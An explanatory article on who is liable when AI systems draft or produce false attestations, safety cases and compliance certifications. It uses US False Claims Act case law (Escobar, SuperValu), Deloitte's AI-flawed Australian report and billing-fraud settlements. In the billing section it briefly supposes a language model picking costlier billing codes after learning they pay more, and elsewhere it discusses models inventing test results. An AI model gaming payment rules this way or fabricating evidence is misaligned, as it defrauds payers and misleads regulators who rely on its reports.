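# Liability for AI-generated attestations in safety cases and compliance certifications

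## What an attestation is, who stands behind it and where AI enters

An attestation is a statement, usually signed, that something meets a stated requirement, made so that other people can rely on it. For example, a foundry may attest that its steel passed a strength test, or a hospital that it provided the treatment on its bill. Regulators and customers can seldom repeat the work themselves, so they act on the statement, and several branches of law let them recover money or punish someone if it turns out to be false. Most of that law developed when a person wrote the statement and knew, or could have found out, whether it was true. AI systems now draft many attestations, produce or grade the evidence behind them, and in some cases send them without anyone reading them. If such an attestation is false, the person who signed it, the signer's firm, the software vendor or an outside assessor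 may be liable, or it may be that nobody is.

An older case that didn't involve AI had several possible defendants. For 32 years Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified the results of strength and toughness tests on steel for US Navy submarines. According to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022), she falsified results for more than 240 productions of steel, about half of what the foundry's owner, Bradken, made for the Navy. A judge sentenced her to 30 months in prison and a $50,000 fine.

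Prosecutors reported no evidence that Bradken's managers knew of the fraud before May 2017, when a lab employee noticed altered test cards. Bradken still paid $10,896,924 to settle the civil claims and accepted a deferred prosecution agreement, under which the government drops a criminal charge after three years if the company keeps to the terms. The managers were partly at fault. The Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* reports that the company told the Navy about the discrepancies but then made misleading statements suggesting that fraud was not the cause. Bradken had billed shipbuilders for the steel as if it met the military specification, and the shipbuilders had billed the Navy. The Navy spent nearly $14 million, more than Bradken paid, assessing the parts and the risk to 30 submarines.

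If software had filled in the test cards, the steel would have been just as weak and the Navy's costs just as high, but there might have been no one who knew, as Elaine Thomas did, that the readings were wrong. Whether anyone was liable would then depend on what the signer stated and knew, and on which law applied.

### Attestations, certifications and safety cases

*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, describes the steps that lead to an attestation. Someone tests, inspects or audits a product against a set of requirements, which produces evidence such as a test report. Someone then decides whether the evidence is good enough. The attestation follows from that decision, so a test report alone is not an attestation.

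In the international vocabulary, ISO/IEC 17000, an attestation is a statement that "fulfilment of specified requirements has been demonstrated". The statement covers the demonstration as well as the product, so an attestation about steel can be false because the steel is weak or because the tests were never done, even if the steel is sound. The second case matters a good deal with AI, since a language model can describe a test that nobody ran.

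Under the standard, a manufacturer's attestation to its own product is a supplier's declaration of conformity, and an independent body's attestation is certification. Carnahan and Phelps write that declarations generally suit products whose failure would do little harm, or markets with suitable penalties for selling bad products or ways to remove them. In such markets, liability partly replaces an outside check. American lawyers use "certification" more loosely, for a company's own assurance to the government that it followed a rule. Neither term creates liability by itself, so any legal force has to come from a statute, a contract or a duty of care. According to a note in the 2020 edition of the vocabulary, reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary page from a European data-infrastructure project, an attestation does not of itself "provide contractual or other legal guarantees".

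A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. It becomes an attestation when a company signs it and offers it to a regulator or customer as grounds for approval. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and car makers, hospitals and AI developers have since adopted it. A safety case commits its signer to more than a test certificate does. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), it must claim that the system is safe enough, not only that the developer followed a standard or ran good tests.

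Holloway, in *Safety Case Notations*, a NASA working paper, gives an example for an industrial control system that is small enough to set out in full:

- Top claim: the control system is acceptably safe.
- Sub-claim 1: the developers have eliminated or sufficiently reduced all identified hazards. There are three. Formal verification, a mathematical proof about the design, rules out hazard H1. Fault tree analysis, which calculates how component failures could combine, puts the catastrophic hazard H2 below one in a million per year and the major hazard H3 below one in a thousand per year. Those are the permitted limits.
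- Sub-claim 2: the developers built the software with the degree of rigour that the hazards call for. Process records show that the primary protection system reached integrity level 4 and the secondary system level 2.
- Context: the list of three hazards comes from an earlier hazard analysis, which the argument takes as given.

The word "identified" is the weak point, because the top claim follows only if the list of hazards is complete. Holloway's example leaves that assumption unstated. If a fourth hazard exists, the top claim can be false even if all the evidence is accurate. Sub-claim 2 may fail too, because the developers used the same list to choose the integrity levels. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which concerns arguments that a model cannot help cyberattackers, states this assumption as a "side-claim" beside the argument, so that a reviewer can challenge it. Feakins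 and colleagues use the field's old term "paper safety" for cases that skip such work and merely rubber-stamp a decision.

Holloway adds that safety arguments are rarely deductive, so they establish their conclusions only to some level of confidence. Because "acceptably safe" is partly a judgement, a claimant will find it harder to prove false than a strength reading, which is either right or wrong.

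### The chain of actors

A 2025 dispute in Australia involved nearly all the relevant parties. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, a set of rules for jobseekers on welfare, and to issue a "Statement of Program Assurance" and a final report. Christopher Rudge, a welfare academic, then noticed that the report credited a law professor with a book well outside her field. Fortune (2025) reported that he had never heard of the book and concluded at once that AI had probably invented it.

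Deloitte (2025) told the Department of Finance in a letter that its staff had used a ChatGPT-based tool chain, with the employment department's consent, to analyse the system's code. Just before issuing the documents, they had also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house tool running on OpenAI models, to shorten a summary of a court case and complete the citations.

The drafting tool is at the start of the chain. It is not a legal person, so a claimant who blames the software has to sue its vendor instead. In this case there were several layers of vendors. OpenAI supplied the models, Microsoft supplied the cloud, and Deloitte itself supplied MyAssist.

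The signer is the person or firm in whose name the attestation is issued, regardless of who or what drafted it. If the signer is real, the relying party has somebody to question. Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala, who sold more than 60,000 aircraft engine parts with forged airworthiness certificates, invented sales and quality managers to sign his paperwork. The Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud* describes how the scheme collapsed in 2023, when an airline asked the manufacturer Safran whether one part was authentic.

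An individual signer normally has an employer, which has more money but often knows less, as at Bradken. An outside assessor is an auditor, certification body or evaluator separate from the party under assessment. Deloitte was the outside assessor of the department's system and also signed the assurance statement. A regulator sets the requirement or decides whether to accept the attestation. The relying party is whoever acts on the attestation. In the submarine case, the Navy was both regulator and relying party, because it wrote the steel standard and took delivery of the boats.

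### Four roles for AI

In this chain, AI can draft the text, produce the evidence, grade the evidence, or trigger a submission that no person reads. The signer knows something different in each case, and most of the law on false statements depends on what the signer knew.

A signer can read every word that an AI system drafts but, unlike an author, doesn't know where each sentence came from. Finding out takes fairly little work, because the signer can check the sources. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that its staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but not all. Six weeks later, in a letter of apology from its chief executive, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Looking up titles would have caught the invented books but not every error. In an enquiry among the papers that the Department of Employment and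 Workplace Relations (2025) released, a journalist pointed to a real article that Deloitte had cited, under a wrong title, for a point about modular software design. The article was about conditions on welfare payments, and someone had to read it to find the mismatch.

Mistakes are harder to find when AI produces the evidence, as it did in the tool chain that analysed the department's code. The signer can test a finding only by redoing part of the analysis. In *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement*, Fina and Suzor of the law firm Miller Shah expect contractors to argue that they did not know a model's outputs were false, because the errors emerged from the model and no employee chose them. Fina and Suzor also point out that a model may have been retrained by the time of a lawsuit, so that the version that produced the evidence no longer exists. The argument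 about ignorance is limited, because a signer who cannot see inside a model can still know whether anyone measured its error rate before relying on it.

A signer who relies on AI to grade the evidence may know only the verdict. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a software "builder" that assembles a safety case and updates it after each round of testing, and a "validator" that government bodies or accredited assessors would use to check that the case is complete and its evidence authentic. What a pass shows depends on what the validator examines. In Holloway's example, a grader that compared the evidence with the hazard list would approve the case with the fourth hazard missing.

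In automated billing, an attestation may be made without anyone reading it. A provider signs one enrolment agreement to submit electronic claims to Medicare, the US health programme for older people. Under CGS Medicare's *J15 HHH EDI Enrollment (Agreement) Form & Instructions*, an identifying number on each later claim is the provider's legal signature and its assurance that it performed the services as billed. The provider answers for claims by its employees and agents, and the agreement stays in force after the person who signed it leaves. Software can therefore issue thousands of attestations under a signature given years earlier by someone who knows nothing about any of the individual claims. The useful evidence is what the provider knew about how the system chose billing codes and whether anyone sampled the results.

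Simple software has already led to a large settlement of this kind. The Department of Justice alleged that from 2017 to 2021 UCHealth, a Colorado hospital group, automatically gave certain emergency visits the most expensive of five billing codes, based on how often staff had checked a patient's vital signs. UCHealth denied the allegations but paid $23 million to settle, so no court ruled on what it knew (CBS News, *UCHealth settles federal fraud case for $23M*). An AI system might arrive at such a rule without anyone writing it. *Navigating the False Claims Act in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the example of a language model that picks higher codes after learning that they pay more, and argues that the provider could still be liable and needs people to verify and audit the coding. A high acceptance rate does not replace these checks. Some vendors advertise that payers accept more than 98%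 of claims without correction, but *AI-Assisted Billing Could Create FCA Pitfalls* (2026), a note by the law firm McGuireWoods, cautions that acceptance does not prove that the coding was right or the treatment necessary.

Putting a doctor back in the process helps only if the doctor exercises some judgement. According to the law firm O'Melveny, federal enforcers have argued that AI prompts "effectively usurp physician judgment". The firm expects enforcers to attack approvals that doctors gave without meaningful review.

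### The legal routes

A false attestation can expose the same people to several kinds of claim at once. The rules vary by country, and the list below leans on US law:

- The False Claims Act penalises knowingly false claims for US federal money. A defendant owes three times the government's losses plus penalties, and whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf for a share of the proceeds, as the Department of Justice explained when it joined such a suit against Georgia Tech. Reckless disregard of the truth is enough.
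- Criminal false-statement law covers people who knowingly and wilfully lie to a federal agency about something material. Thomas pleaded guilty to a related offence, major fraud against the United States. Prosecutors must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, so a signer who carelessly trusted an AI draft is a poor target.
- Some regulatory duties need no fault. A regulator may be able to order a recall or withdraw an approval without showing that anyone knew of the defect, and Medicare's billing terms provide for the adjustment of any incorrect payment that an audit uncovers.
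- Negligence and negligent misrepresentation are for careless falsehoods. The claimant must usually show that the signer owed it a duty of care, and for misrepresentation that it reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. Strangers to the transaction often fail on the duty.
- Contract law gives the customer what it paid for, whatever the signer knew. The Australian department asked Deloitte to repay its final instalment of A$97,587.11 on the ground that payment depended on a report of professional quality. Contracts and statutes can also cap what a firm owes, and Deloitte's letterhead cites an approved scheme that limits its liability.
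- Professional discipline applies to people with a licence, such as lawyers and engineers. A disciplinary body can often act although nobody lost money, but it has no hold over an unlicensed software vendor.

### Five questions for each case

The routes differ in what a claimant must prove, but falsity, scienter, materiality, causation and damages account for most of it.

Falsity means the statement was untrue when the signer made it. Thomas's test cards were plainly false. A claim that an AI product is accurate or safe can only be judged against a standard, and the facts behind the claim can change. Lee and colleagues note that outside suppliers may update the model inside a product without the product owner's control, so an attestation that was true in March may no longer describe the product in June.

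Scienter is the state of mind that a law requires. Contract claims mostly don't require it, criminal charges require a high degree of it, and the False Claims Act requires something in between. AI disrupts the older rules on scienter most, because a false statement no longer implies that some person knew it was false.

A falsehood is material if it could influence, or would be likely to influence, the relying party's decision. A false statement about the strength of submarine steel clearly meets that test. Deloitte maintained that its corrections left the findings and recommendations unchanged, in effect arguing that the errors were immaterial. The department replied that wrong citations risked undermining the credibility of the analysis, and it published another corrected version in February 2026. Fina and Suzor foresee a further difficulty when the government buys AI knowing that it makes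 mistakes, because the seller can argue that the buyer had already accepted some error.

Causation links the falsehood to the loss. In the Bradken case, the shipbuilders' invoices connected the two. When an official reads an AI system's output before making a decision, Fina and Suzor expect defendants to argue that the official's judgement caused the harm.

Damages are the losses the falsehood caused, which need not be related to the price of the thing attested. Zamora's parts sold for £6.9 million but cost airlines and manufacturers an estimated £39.3 million, and aircraft were grounded around the world. The Australian department asked only for its last instalment back, and did not estimate in its letter any harm from having relied on the report.

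## When a false certification matters: the Escobar ruling

Elaine Thomas wrote false readings on her test cards, so nobody disputed what the cards stated. It was harder to say what a mental health clinic in Lawrence, Massachusetts, had certified, because its bills to the government did not mention whether its staff held licences. The dispute over those bills led to *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), in which the Supreme Court gave the main US ruling on materiality and on implied certification, the theory that a request for payment can itself assert compliance with requirements it does not mention. "Ex rel." means that private people sued on the government's behalf, in this case Carmen Correa and Julio Escobar, the mother and stepfather of a patient who had died.

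The Court took the facts from their complaint, which it had to treat as true at that stage. Correa's daughter, Yarushka Rivera, was a teenager on Medicaid, the joint federal and state health programme for poor or disabled people. Five staff members treated her at the clinic, Arbour Counseling Services, and only one was properly licensed. The woman who diagnosed her with bipolar disorder called herself a psychologist with a doctorate, but the degree came from an unaccredited internet college and the state had refused her a licence. Another woman, whom the clinic presented as a psychiatrist, was a nurse who could prescribe drugs only under supervision, and nobody supervised her. Yarushka reacted badly to a drug the nurse prescribed, had a seizure in May 2009 and died at 17 after a second seizure that October.

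A counsellor at the clinic later told her parents how few of the staff had licences. They learned that about 23 unlicensed employees had been counselling patients and prescribing drugs without supervision. The clinic had billed Medicaid using codes for services such as "Individual Therapy". Its claims also included staff identification numbers that correspond to job titles, and one employee had registered as a clinical social worker without the credentials.

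### What a bill can assert without mentioning it

Universal Health Services, whose subsidiary owned the clinic, argued that a company makes no representation by asking for payment, so it had stated nothing false. Appeals courts had disagreed about this. The Seventh Circuit allowed claims based only on express falsehoods. Other courts also allowed claims based on implied falsehoods, though some of these courts did so only when the broken rule was labeled a "condition of payment".

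The justices unanimously accepted the theory, at least where a claim meets two conditions:

- The claim makes specific representations about the goods or services, beyond asking for money.
- The claimant has broken a material requirement of a statute, regulation or contract, and its silence about the breach turns those representations into misleading half-truths.

The Court's example of a half-truth was a land seller who tells the buyer about two roads that the city may build near the property, but leaves out a third that might cut through it. Everything the seller said was true, but the buyer will assume the list is complete. Similarly, anyone who read that a social worker had counselled a teenager would assume the social worker had the required qualifications.

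The Court did not decide whether every bill implicitly asserts that the sender is entitled to the money. A bare invoice for "October services" may therefore be safer than one that describes tests and reviewers, because each detail is a representation that an omission could make misleading. A contractor that lets a language model expand its invoices may take on more of this risk without noticing.

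### The materiality test

The False Claims Act defines a falsehood as material if it has "a natural tendency to influence", or is capable of influencing, the payment of money. (Some state laws on what AI developers say about safety also require a falsehood to be material.) The government's lawyers read this definition broadly, arguing that a breach was material whenever the government could lawfully refuse to pay and the contractor knew it. The justices asked about a health contractor whose contract required American-made staplers. On the government's view, the contractor would violate the Act if it billed for its services without disclosing that its staplers were foreign, even if officials routinely paid such bills knowing the staplers were foreign.

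The Court rejected that view and called its own standard "demanding". A judge has to consider how the falsehood would affect, or did affect, the recipient's behaviour, and no single fact is decisive.

If an agency has called a requirement a condition of payment, that is evidence that the requirement is material, but the label can't make a trivial rule material. Otherwise an agency could label all of its rules, and contractors facing thousands of them would not know which ones mattered. A contractor can also be liable for violating a requirement that has no such label. The Court gave the example of a government order for guns that did not specify that the guns must shoot. A seller who knew that the government routinely cancels such contracts when the guns don't shoot would know that the requirement was material, and a seller who failed to realise it would be at least reckless.

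Materiality also depends on how important the breach is to the deal. Minor or insubstantial breaches are never material. A falsehood is material if it goes to "the very essence of the bargain", a phrase the Court quoted from a 1931 New York opinion. The Court also cited a case in which contractors rigged their bids for public works while certifying that they had not colluded. The government would never have put money into those projects if its agents had known about the collusion.

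The best evidence of materiality is often what the government does when it learns of a breach. If it consistently refuses to pay over a certain kind of breach, and the contractor knows this, the breach is probably material. If it pays a claim in full with actual knowledge of the breach, that is "very strong evidence" that the breach is not material. If it regularly pays similar claims with such knowledge and has signalled no change in position, that is also strong evidence. An agency that pays without knowing that a model invented a test result does not show that it considered the test unimportant.

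Defendants can challenge materiality early. The Court expected judges to dismiss suits that don't plead specific facts showing that the false statement was material, before the parties spend years collecting documents.

### The remand and later rulings

The Supreme Court sent the case back to the First Circuit, the appeals court that had earlier ruled for the parents. Stahl (2016) wrote for that court in *United States ex rel. Escobar v. Universal Health Services* that it had "little difficulty" finding the alleged breaches material. Constantine Cannon's *First Circuit Weighs in on Supreme Court’s Materiality Standard in Escobar Remand*, a law firm's note, lists the court's reasons. The parents had adequately alleged that compliance was a condition of payment. Licensing and supervision were central to the state's contract with the company. Nothing in the record showed that the state had paid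 the claims while knowing of the breaches.

Massachusetts joined the suit in April 2017 and later settled with Universal Health Services and the clinic over the unlicensed staff. According to the State AG Report, the company also agreed to pay $117 million in a wider federal settlement of 18 whistleblower suits. No jury decided whether the clinic's breaches were material.

Early on, the new test seemed to change appeals courts' reasoning more than their results. Crowell & Moring's *Materiality Rules Escobar Changes the Game* (2017) notes that the circuits agreed the Supreme Court had set a stricter test, yet in all three remanded cases the courts reached the same decision on materiality as before.

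Evidence of what officials knew has had larger effects. In *United States ex rel. Harman v. Trinity Industries* (2017), the Fifth Circuit threw out a $663 million judgment against a highway guardrail maker that had changed a part without telling the Federal Highway Administration. The agency had heard the whistleblower's allegations and still kept the guardrails eligible for federal money.

The Fourth Circuit reached the opposite result the same year in *United States ex rel. Badr v. Triple Canopy*. A security company had allegedly billed for guards at an air base in Iraq who could not pass a shooting test, and falsified their scorecards. The court relied partly on the cover-up, since a company that thought the scores unimportant would have had little reason to forge them. That inference won't help much if an AI system invented the scores, because nobody decided they were worth forging. A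 claimant would need other evidence that the buyer cared about the test.

More recently, courts have looked at whether a certification describes present facts or promises future conduct. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a suit against Detroit over its transport service for disabled passengers. The whistleblowers alleged that the city's performance reports used a 40-minute pickup window when the federal rule was 30 minutes. The city had certified that it "agrees to comply" with federal requirements. In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit held that this was a promise about future conduct, which could not support a false-certification claim. On that reasoning, "an engineer will review every AI-drafted report" is much safer to sign than "an engineer has reviewed this report". The customer may still be able to sue for breach of contract if no engineer ever reviews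 the reports.

### Writing materiality into the contract

The Trump administration has tried to settle in advance whether compliance with rules on workplace discrimination is material. The White House order *Addressing DEI Discrimination by Federal Contractors*, signed in March 2026, requires federal contracts to include a clause barring "racially discriminatory DEI activities" (diversity, equity and inclusion). A contractor that accepts the clause also recognises that compliance is material to the government's payment decisions under the False Claims Act. A January 2025 order had already called for a similar acknowledgement. According to the law firm McDermott (2026), agencies had to put the new clause in all solicitations from April 24, 2026 and add it to existing contracts by July 24, with some discretion over contracts ending that year.

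Under the *Escobar* ruling, such a clause is evidence that the government cares about the requirement, and it makes it harder for the contractor to deny knowing that. But the contractor's agreement can't make a trivial breach, such as using a foreign stapler, material. How agencies respond to violations should count for more. The order tells them to cancel, terminate or suspend contracts when a contractor breaks the clause, and a record of cancellations would be far better evidence of materiality than the clause alone. The ban on discriminatory activities is also a promise about what the contractor "will not" do, so the reasoning in the Detroit case could be a further obstacle.

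IBM agreed to pay $17,077,043 in April 2026. The Justice Department alleges in *IBM Pays $17 Million to Resolve Allegations of Discrimination* that the company tied bonuses to demographic targets and changed interview criteria on the basis of race or sex, after certifying that it would not discriminate. Deloitte agreed to pay $21.5 million in August over similar allegations. Both settlements concerned an earlier equal-opportunity clause, as Crowell & Moring points out in *DOJ’s Civil Rights Fraud Initiative Claims Another DEI-Related FCA Settlement* (2026), so neither tested the new materiality wording.

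The IBM and Deloitte settlements tested very little law. The Justice Department's announcement describes the IBM claims as "allegations only". Deloitte denied the allegations, and Schneider and Stauber (2026), in *DOJ Announces Second DEI-Related False Claims Act Settlement*, note that its settlement does not establish that the programmes were unlawful. The settlement does not establish materiality either, and Sidley's *DOJ Announces Second Settlement Resolving FCA Allegations Based on Employment Discrimination*, another law firm's note, leaves open whether the government could have shown that the alleged violations were material to any payment decision. The note adds that the Justice Department did not make Deloitte change its practices.

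Both sides would have had arguments at trial. Brenna Jenny, a senior Justice Department official, treated compliance with discrimination law as a core condition of receiving federal money in a February 2026 speech, according to Gibson Dunn's summary. A contractor could reply that earlier administrations encouraged diversity programmes. The allegations against Deloitte go back to 2017, and if officials knew of its practices and paid anyway, those payments would be strong evidence for the company. This argument is weaker for bills sent after the 2025 order, because by then the government had signalled a change in position.

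An agency could write the same kind of clause about AI, for example by having contractors agree that disclosing AI-drafted test reports is material. The clause would be stronger evidence of materiality if the agency also rejected reports that broke the rule.

### Twelve invoices

Suppose a contractor maintains the fire alarms in a federal laboratory for $100,000 a month. It sends twelve monthly invoices, each with a safety certification drafted by an AI tool and signed by a manager. Each certification states that the alarms passed that month's test under the standard named in the contract.

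If the certifications are false, material and knowingly made, the Act's triple damages and penalties apply. The Justice Department's July 2025 adjustment for inflation put the penalty at $14,308 to $28,619 for each false claim. Courts usually measure the loss as the difference between what the government paid and what the goods or services were worth, so the total depends heavily on whether the work had any value:

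| Situation | Loss | Tripled | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve months' work was worthless | $1,200,000 | $3,600,000 | $171,696 to $343,428 | $3,771,696 to $3,943,428 |
| Each month's work was worth $80,000 | $240,000 | $720,000 | $171,696 to $343,428 | $891,696 to $1,063,428 |
| The work was worth the full price | $0 | $0 | $171,696 to $343,428 | $171,696 to $343,428 |
| One certification was false and that month's work was worthless | $100,000 | $300,000 | $14,308 to $28,619 | $314,308 to $328,619 |

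Liability also depends on the number of invoices. A single yearly bill for $1.2 million would carry one penalty, but thousands of small claims submitted by software could carry penalties larger than the loss. Gibson Dunn reports a March 2026 judgment of about $31 million against a salesman in a pharmacy kickback case. About $14.7 million was penalties and $16.3 million was tripled damages, which implies an actual loss of about $5.4 million.

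Companies that settle usually pay less than the formula of triple damages plus penalties would give. Deloitte's $21.5 million settlement included $9.995 million in restitution, according to *DEI programs face continuing FCA scrutiny after Deloitte settlement* (Tarosky, Belk and colleagues, 2026). Deloitte received credit for cooperating and paid about 2.15 times the restitution amount. Tripling the restitution would have given almost $30 million before any penalties.

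Whether the fire-alarm contractor owes anything under the Act depends on what the AI tool got wrong.

**A wrong citation.** The certification names an outdated edition of the alarm standard, but the technicians used the current one. The laboratory got the tests it paid for, and an official who noticed would probably ask for a corrected page and pay the invoice. The Court excluded insubstantial breaches like this one, even if the contract makes accurate paperwork a condition of payment. It would be different if the technicians had followed the outdated edition and skipped a test that the current one requires. Citations also matter more when the customer is buying research, as the Australian government was from Deloitte.

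**An invented test result.** The certification states that the alarms passed a test that nobody ran. The false statement is very likely material, since the laboratory is paying to find out whether its alarms work. In a similar case, two asphalt companies agreed in February 2026 to pay $30 million over allegations that they skipped required tests on federally funded road projects and submitted data copied from earlier submissions. If a later test shows that the alarms had worked, the government's loss may be smaller, but the invented result could still have influenced its decision to pay.

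The contractor's best defence on materiality would be that officials learned of the fabrication and kept paying in full. Officials might keep paying because they can't leave a laboratory without alarm maintenance, so payment doesn't always show that the fabrication was immaterial. A bill introduced in Minnesota in April 2026 would amend the state's false claims law so that payment despite knowledge of fraud does not decide materiality.

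Suppose the alarms passed and the certification is accurate, but the contractor never disclosed that AI wrote it. If no rule or contract term requires disclosure, the contractor has not hidden a breach, and its statement that the alarms passed is not misleading. If the contract does require disclosure, the contractor has broken it, but a claimant must still show that officials would have cared. Evidence that officials rejected other AI-drafted certifications would support the claim, while evidence that they knowingly accepted them would weaken it. The certification's wording may matter more than the use of AI. A certification that begins "I have personally reviewed the test records" is false if the manager only pasted in the tool's draft, and the laboratory may well have paid for that review.

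### Whether whistleblowers can keep suing

The federal government declined to join the *Escobar* suit, so there would have been no case without the parents. The Deloitte settlement also began with a private suit. The group that brought it, which opposes racial preferences, received $4.3 million of the proceeds. Defendants have been arguing that such suits are unconstitutional because they let people whom the President did not appoint enforce federal law.

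In 2024 a federal judge in Florida accepted a version of that argument in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates*, a family doctor's suit against her employer and others. The judge held that whistleblowers act as federal officers, so the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the government to appoint them. The Eleventh Circuit unanimously vacated that decision on September 1, 2026. It held that whistleblowers are not officers, because they do not occupy a "continuing position" established by law (Barnes & Thornburg's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions Against Appointments Clause Challenge*).

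Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) explains that the trial court must still consider two other constitutional clauses, which give executive power to the President and require him to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. Similar challenges are pending in the Third and Fifth Circuits. The Third Circuit heard arguments in March 2026 in an appeal from a $1.64 billion award, and three Supreme Court justices have encouraged such challenges, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions*.

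If a challenge succeeded, the government could still sue over false certifications itself under the same materiality test, but far fewer cases might come to light. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 suits in the 2025 fiscal year, while the government opened 401 investigations of its own, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B*. An employee who watched a manager sign an AI draft without reading it would lose the right to sue on the government's behalf and the financial reward that comes with it.

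## What the signer must have known: the SuperValu ruling and a false cybersecurity score

The False Claims Act applies only to people and companies that act "knowingly", its term for scienter, so a manager doesn't violate it merely by signing a fire-alarm certification that an AI tool invented. The main ruling on "knowingly" is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023), a case about prescription drug prices.

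Medicare and Medicaid often cap what they pay for a drug at the pharmacy's "usual and customary" charge to the public. The supermarket chains SuperValu and Safeway offered pharmacy customers discounts for years but reported the higher retail prices to the government. If a pharmacy listed a drug at $30 but sold it for $10 to anyone who mentioned a rival's price, the government might pay $20 too much.

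The trial court held that SuperValu's discounted prices were its usual and customary prices, so its claims were false. It still ruled for both companies on scienter, and the Seventh Circuit agreed. *It's Objectively Reasonable That the False Claims Act Requires an Objective Scienter* (2021), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, sets out the two-part defence that the appeals court accepted. The company's reading of the rule had to be objectively reasonable, and there had to be no authoritative guidance that could have warned it away from that reading. What the company believed at the time was irrelevant. A pharmacy could therefore submit claims it thought were false and defend them years later with a reasonable reading of the rule that its lawyers had since found.

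The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this defence and held that scienter depends on the defendant's own knowledge and beliefs. The Seventh Circuit had reasoned that other people might honestly misread an unclear phrase, without finding that the pharmacies had done so. The justices did not see why that possibility should excuse a company that knew better. According to the Employment Law Group, a firm that represents whistleblowers, Justice Thomas drew a comparison with a driver who speeds past a sign requiring "reasonable" speeds after a police officer has told him what speed would be unreasonable.

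The pharmacies also argued that they had at most misstated the law, which traditional fraud rules don't cover. The Court replied that they had made a statement of fact by telling the government what their usual and customary prices were, rather than what "usual and customary" means. A contractor that reports a test result or a security score makes the same kind of statement, even if experts disagree about parts of the standard.

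### Three states of mind

The Congressional Research Service (2023), which briefs members of Congress, quotes the statute's definition of "knowingly". Any one of three states of mind is enough, and the Court explained each of them:

- "Actual knowledge of the information" means that the defendant is aware that the claim is false.
- "Deliberate ignorance of the truth or falsity of the information" means that the defendant is aware of a substantial risk that the statement is false and intentionally avoids finding out.
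- "Reckless disregard of the truth or falsity of the information" means that the defendant is conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the claim is false and submits it anyway.

Courts assess what the defendant knew when it submitted the claim. If a company honestly believed a claim it submitted in March, learning in June that the claim was false doesn't make the March submission fraudulent, but the company can't keep submitting the same claim after that.

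On the Court's explanation, even a reckless defendant has noticed the risk. But other parts of civil law also recognise an objective form of recklessness, which covers a person who fails to notice a risk "so obvious that it should have been known". The Court mentioned this form in a footnote, quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *Supreme Court Again Tightens FCA Intent, But Tricky Questions Linger*, but did not decide whether it applies to the False Claims Act. The pharmacies' case didn't depend on that question, because there was evidence of what they actually thought. The question may well matter in cases about AI-drafted attestations, since many signers will be able to say it never occurred to them that the tool might invent a test.

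### The SuperValu verdict

The case went back to Illinois for a trial in February 2025. *United States of America et al v. Supervalu Inc et al* (Myerscough, 2025), the trial judge's later opinion, describes the evidence on what the company knew. SuperValu's executives testified that they believed matching competitors' prices had no effect on the usual and customary price, but their emails suggested otherwise. The executive team had called its approach to price matching "stealthy" and acknowledged that treating the practice as "routine" would affect the integrity of the price it reported. Pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that administer drug coverage, had also reminded SuperValu that its reported prices must include a "competitor's matched price".

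The jury found that SuperValu had knowingly submitted false claims, but that the whistleblowers had not proved the government lost money as a result, so the company owed nothing. The whistleblowers asked for civil penalties anyway, arguing that penalties don't require a loss. Some appeals courts have accepted that view. Judge Myerscough refused in October 2025 because the Seventh Circuit requires claimants to prove causation and has not yet decided whether a claim for penalties alone is an exception.

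Both sides appealed, and the Seventh Circuit heard arguments in November 2026. Law360's *7th Circ. Mulls FCA Penalties For SuperValu Without Damages* reports that one judge called the possible penalties, which could run to billions of dollars, "mind-boggling". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group, has urged the court not to allow extraordinary penalties where the government lost nothing. If the fire-alarm contractor's work was worth the full price despite the false certifications, the contractor would owe penalties but no damages in courts that allow penalties without a loss, and nothing in Illinois if Myerscough's ruling stands.

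### A cybersecurity score of 104

Few companies call their own conduct "stealthy" in writing, so in a case about a compliance score, the best evidence of what the signer knew may be a second score that contradicts the first.

MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had Army and Air Force contracts that required it to implement every security control in NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard. Contractors assess themselves against the standard and report a score to the Department of Defense. A contractor scores 110 if every control is in place and loses up to five points for each missing control, to a minimum of -203.

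The Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* gives most of the chronology:

- In January 2021, MORSECORP reported a score of 104.
- In July 2022, an outside cybersecurity consultant told the company that its score was actually -142.
- In January 2023, the company's head of security, Kevin Berich, filed a whistleblower suit against it and its chief executive, as Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* reports.
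- About two months later, the government served a subpoena concerning the company's cybersecurity practices.
- In June 2023, three months after the subpoena and eleven months after the consultant's warning, MORSECORP updated its score.
- In March 2025, it agreed to pay $4.6 million, of which Berich received $851,000.

MORSECORP admitted the facts about its scores and accepted responsibility for them. It also admitted that until January 2021, when it reported the score of 104, it had no consolidated written security plan for each system its contracts covered. It did not admit that anyone knew at the time that the score was wrong. A claimant would have had to prove that with other evidence. The lack of plans might have helped, because it is hard to see how a company could grade its security with confidence without them.

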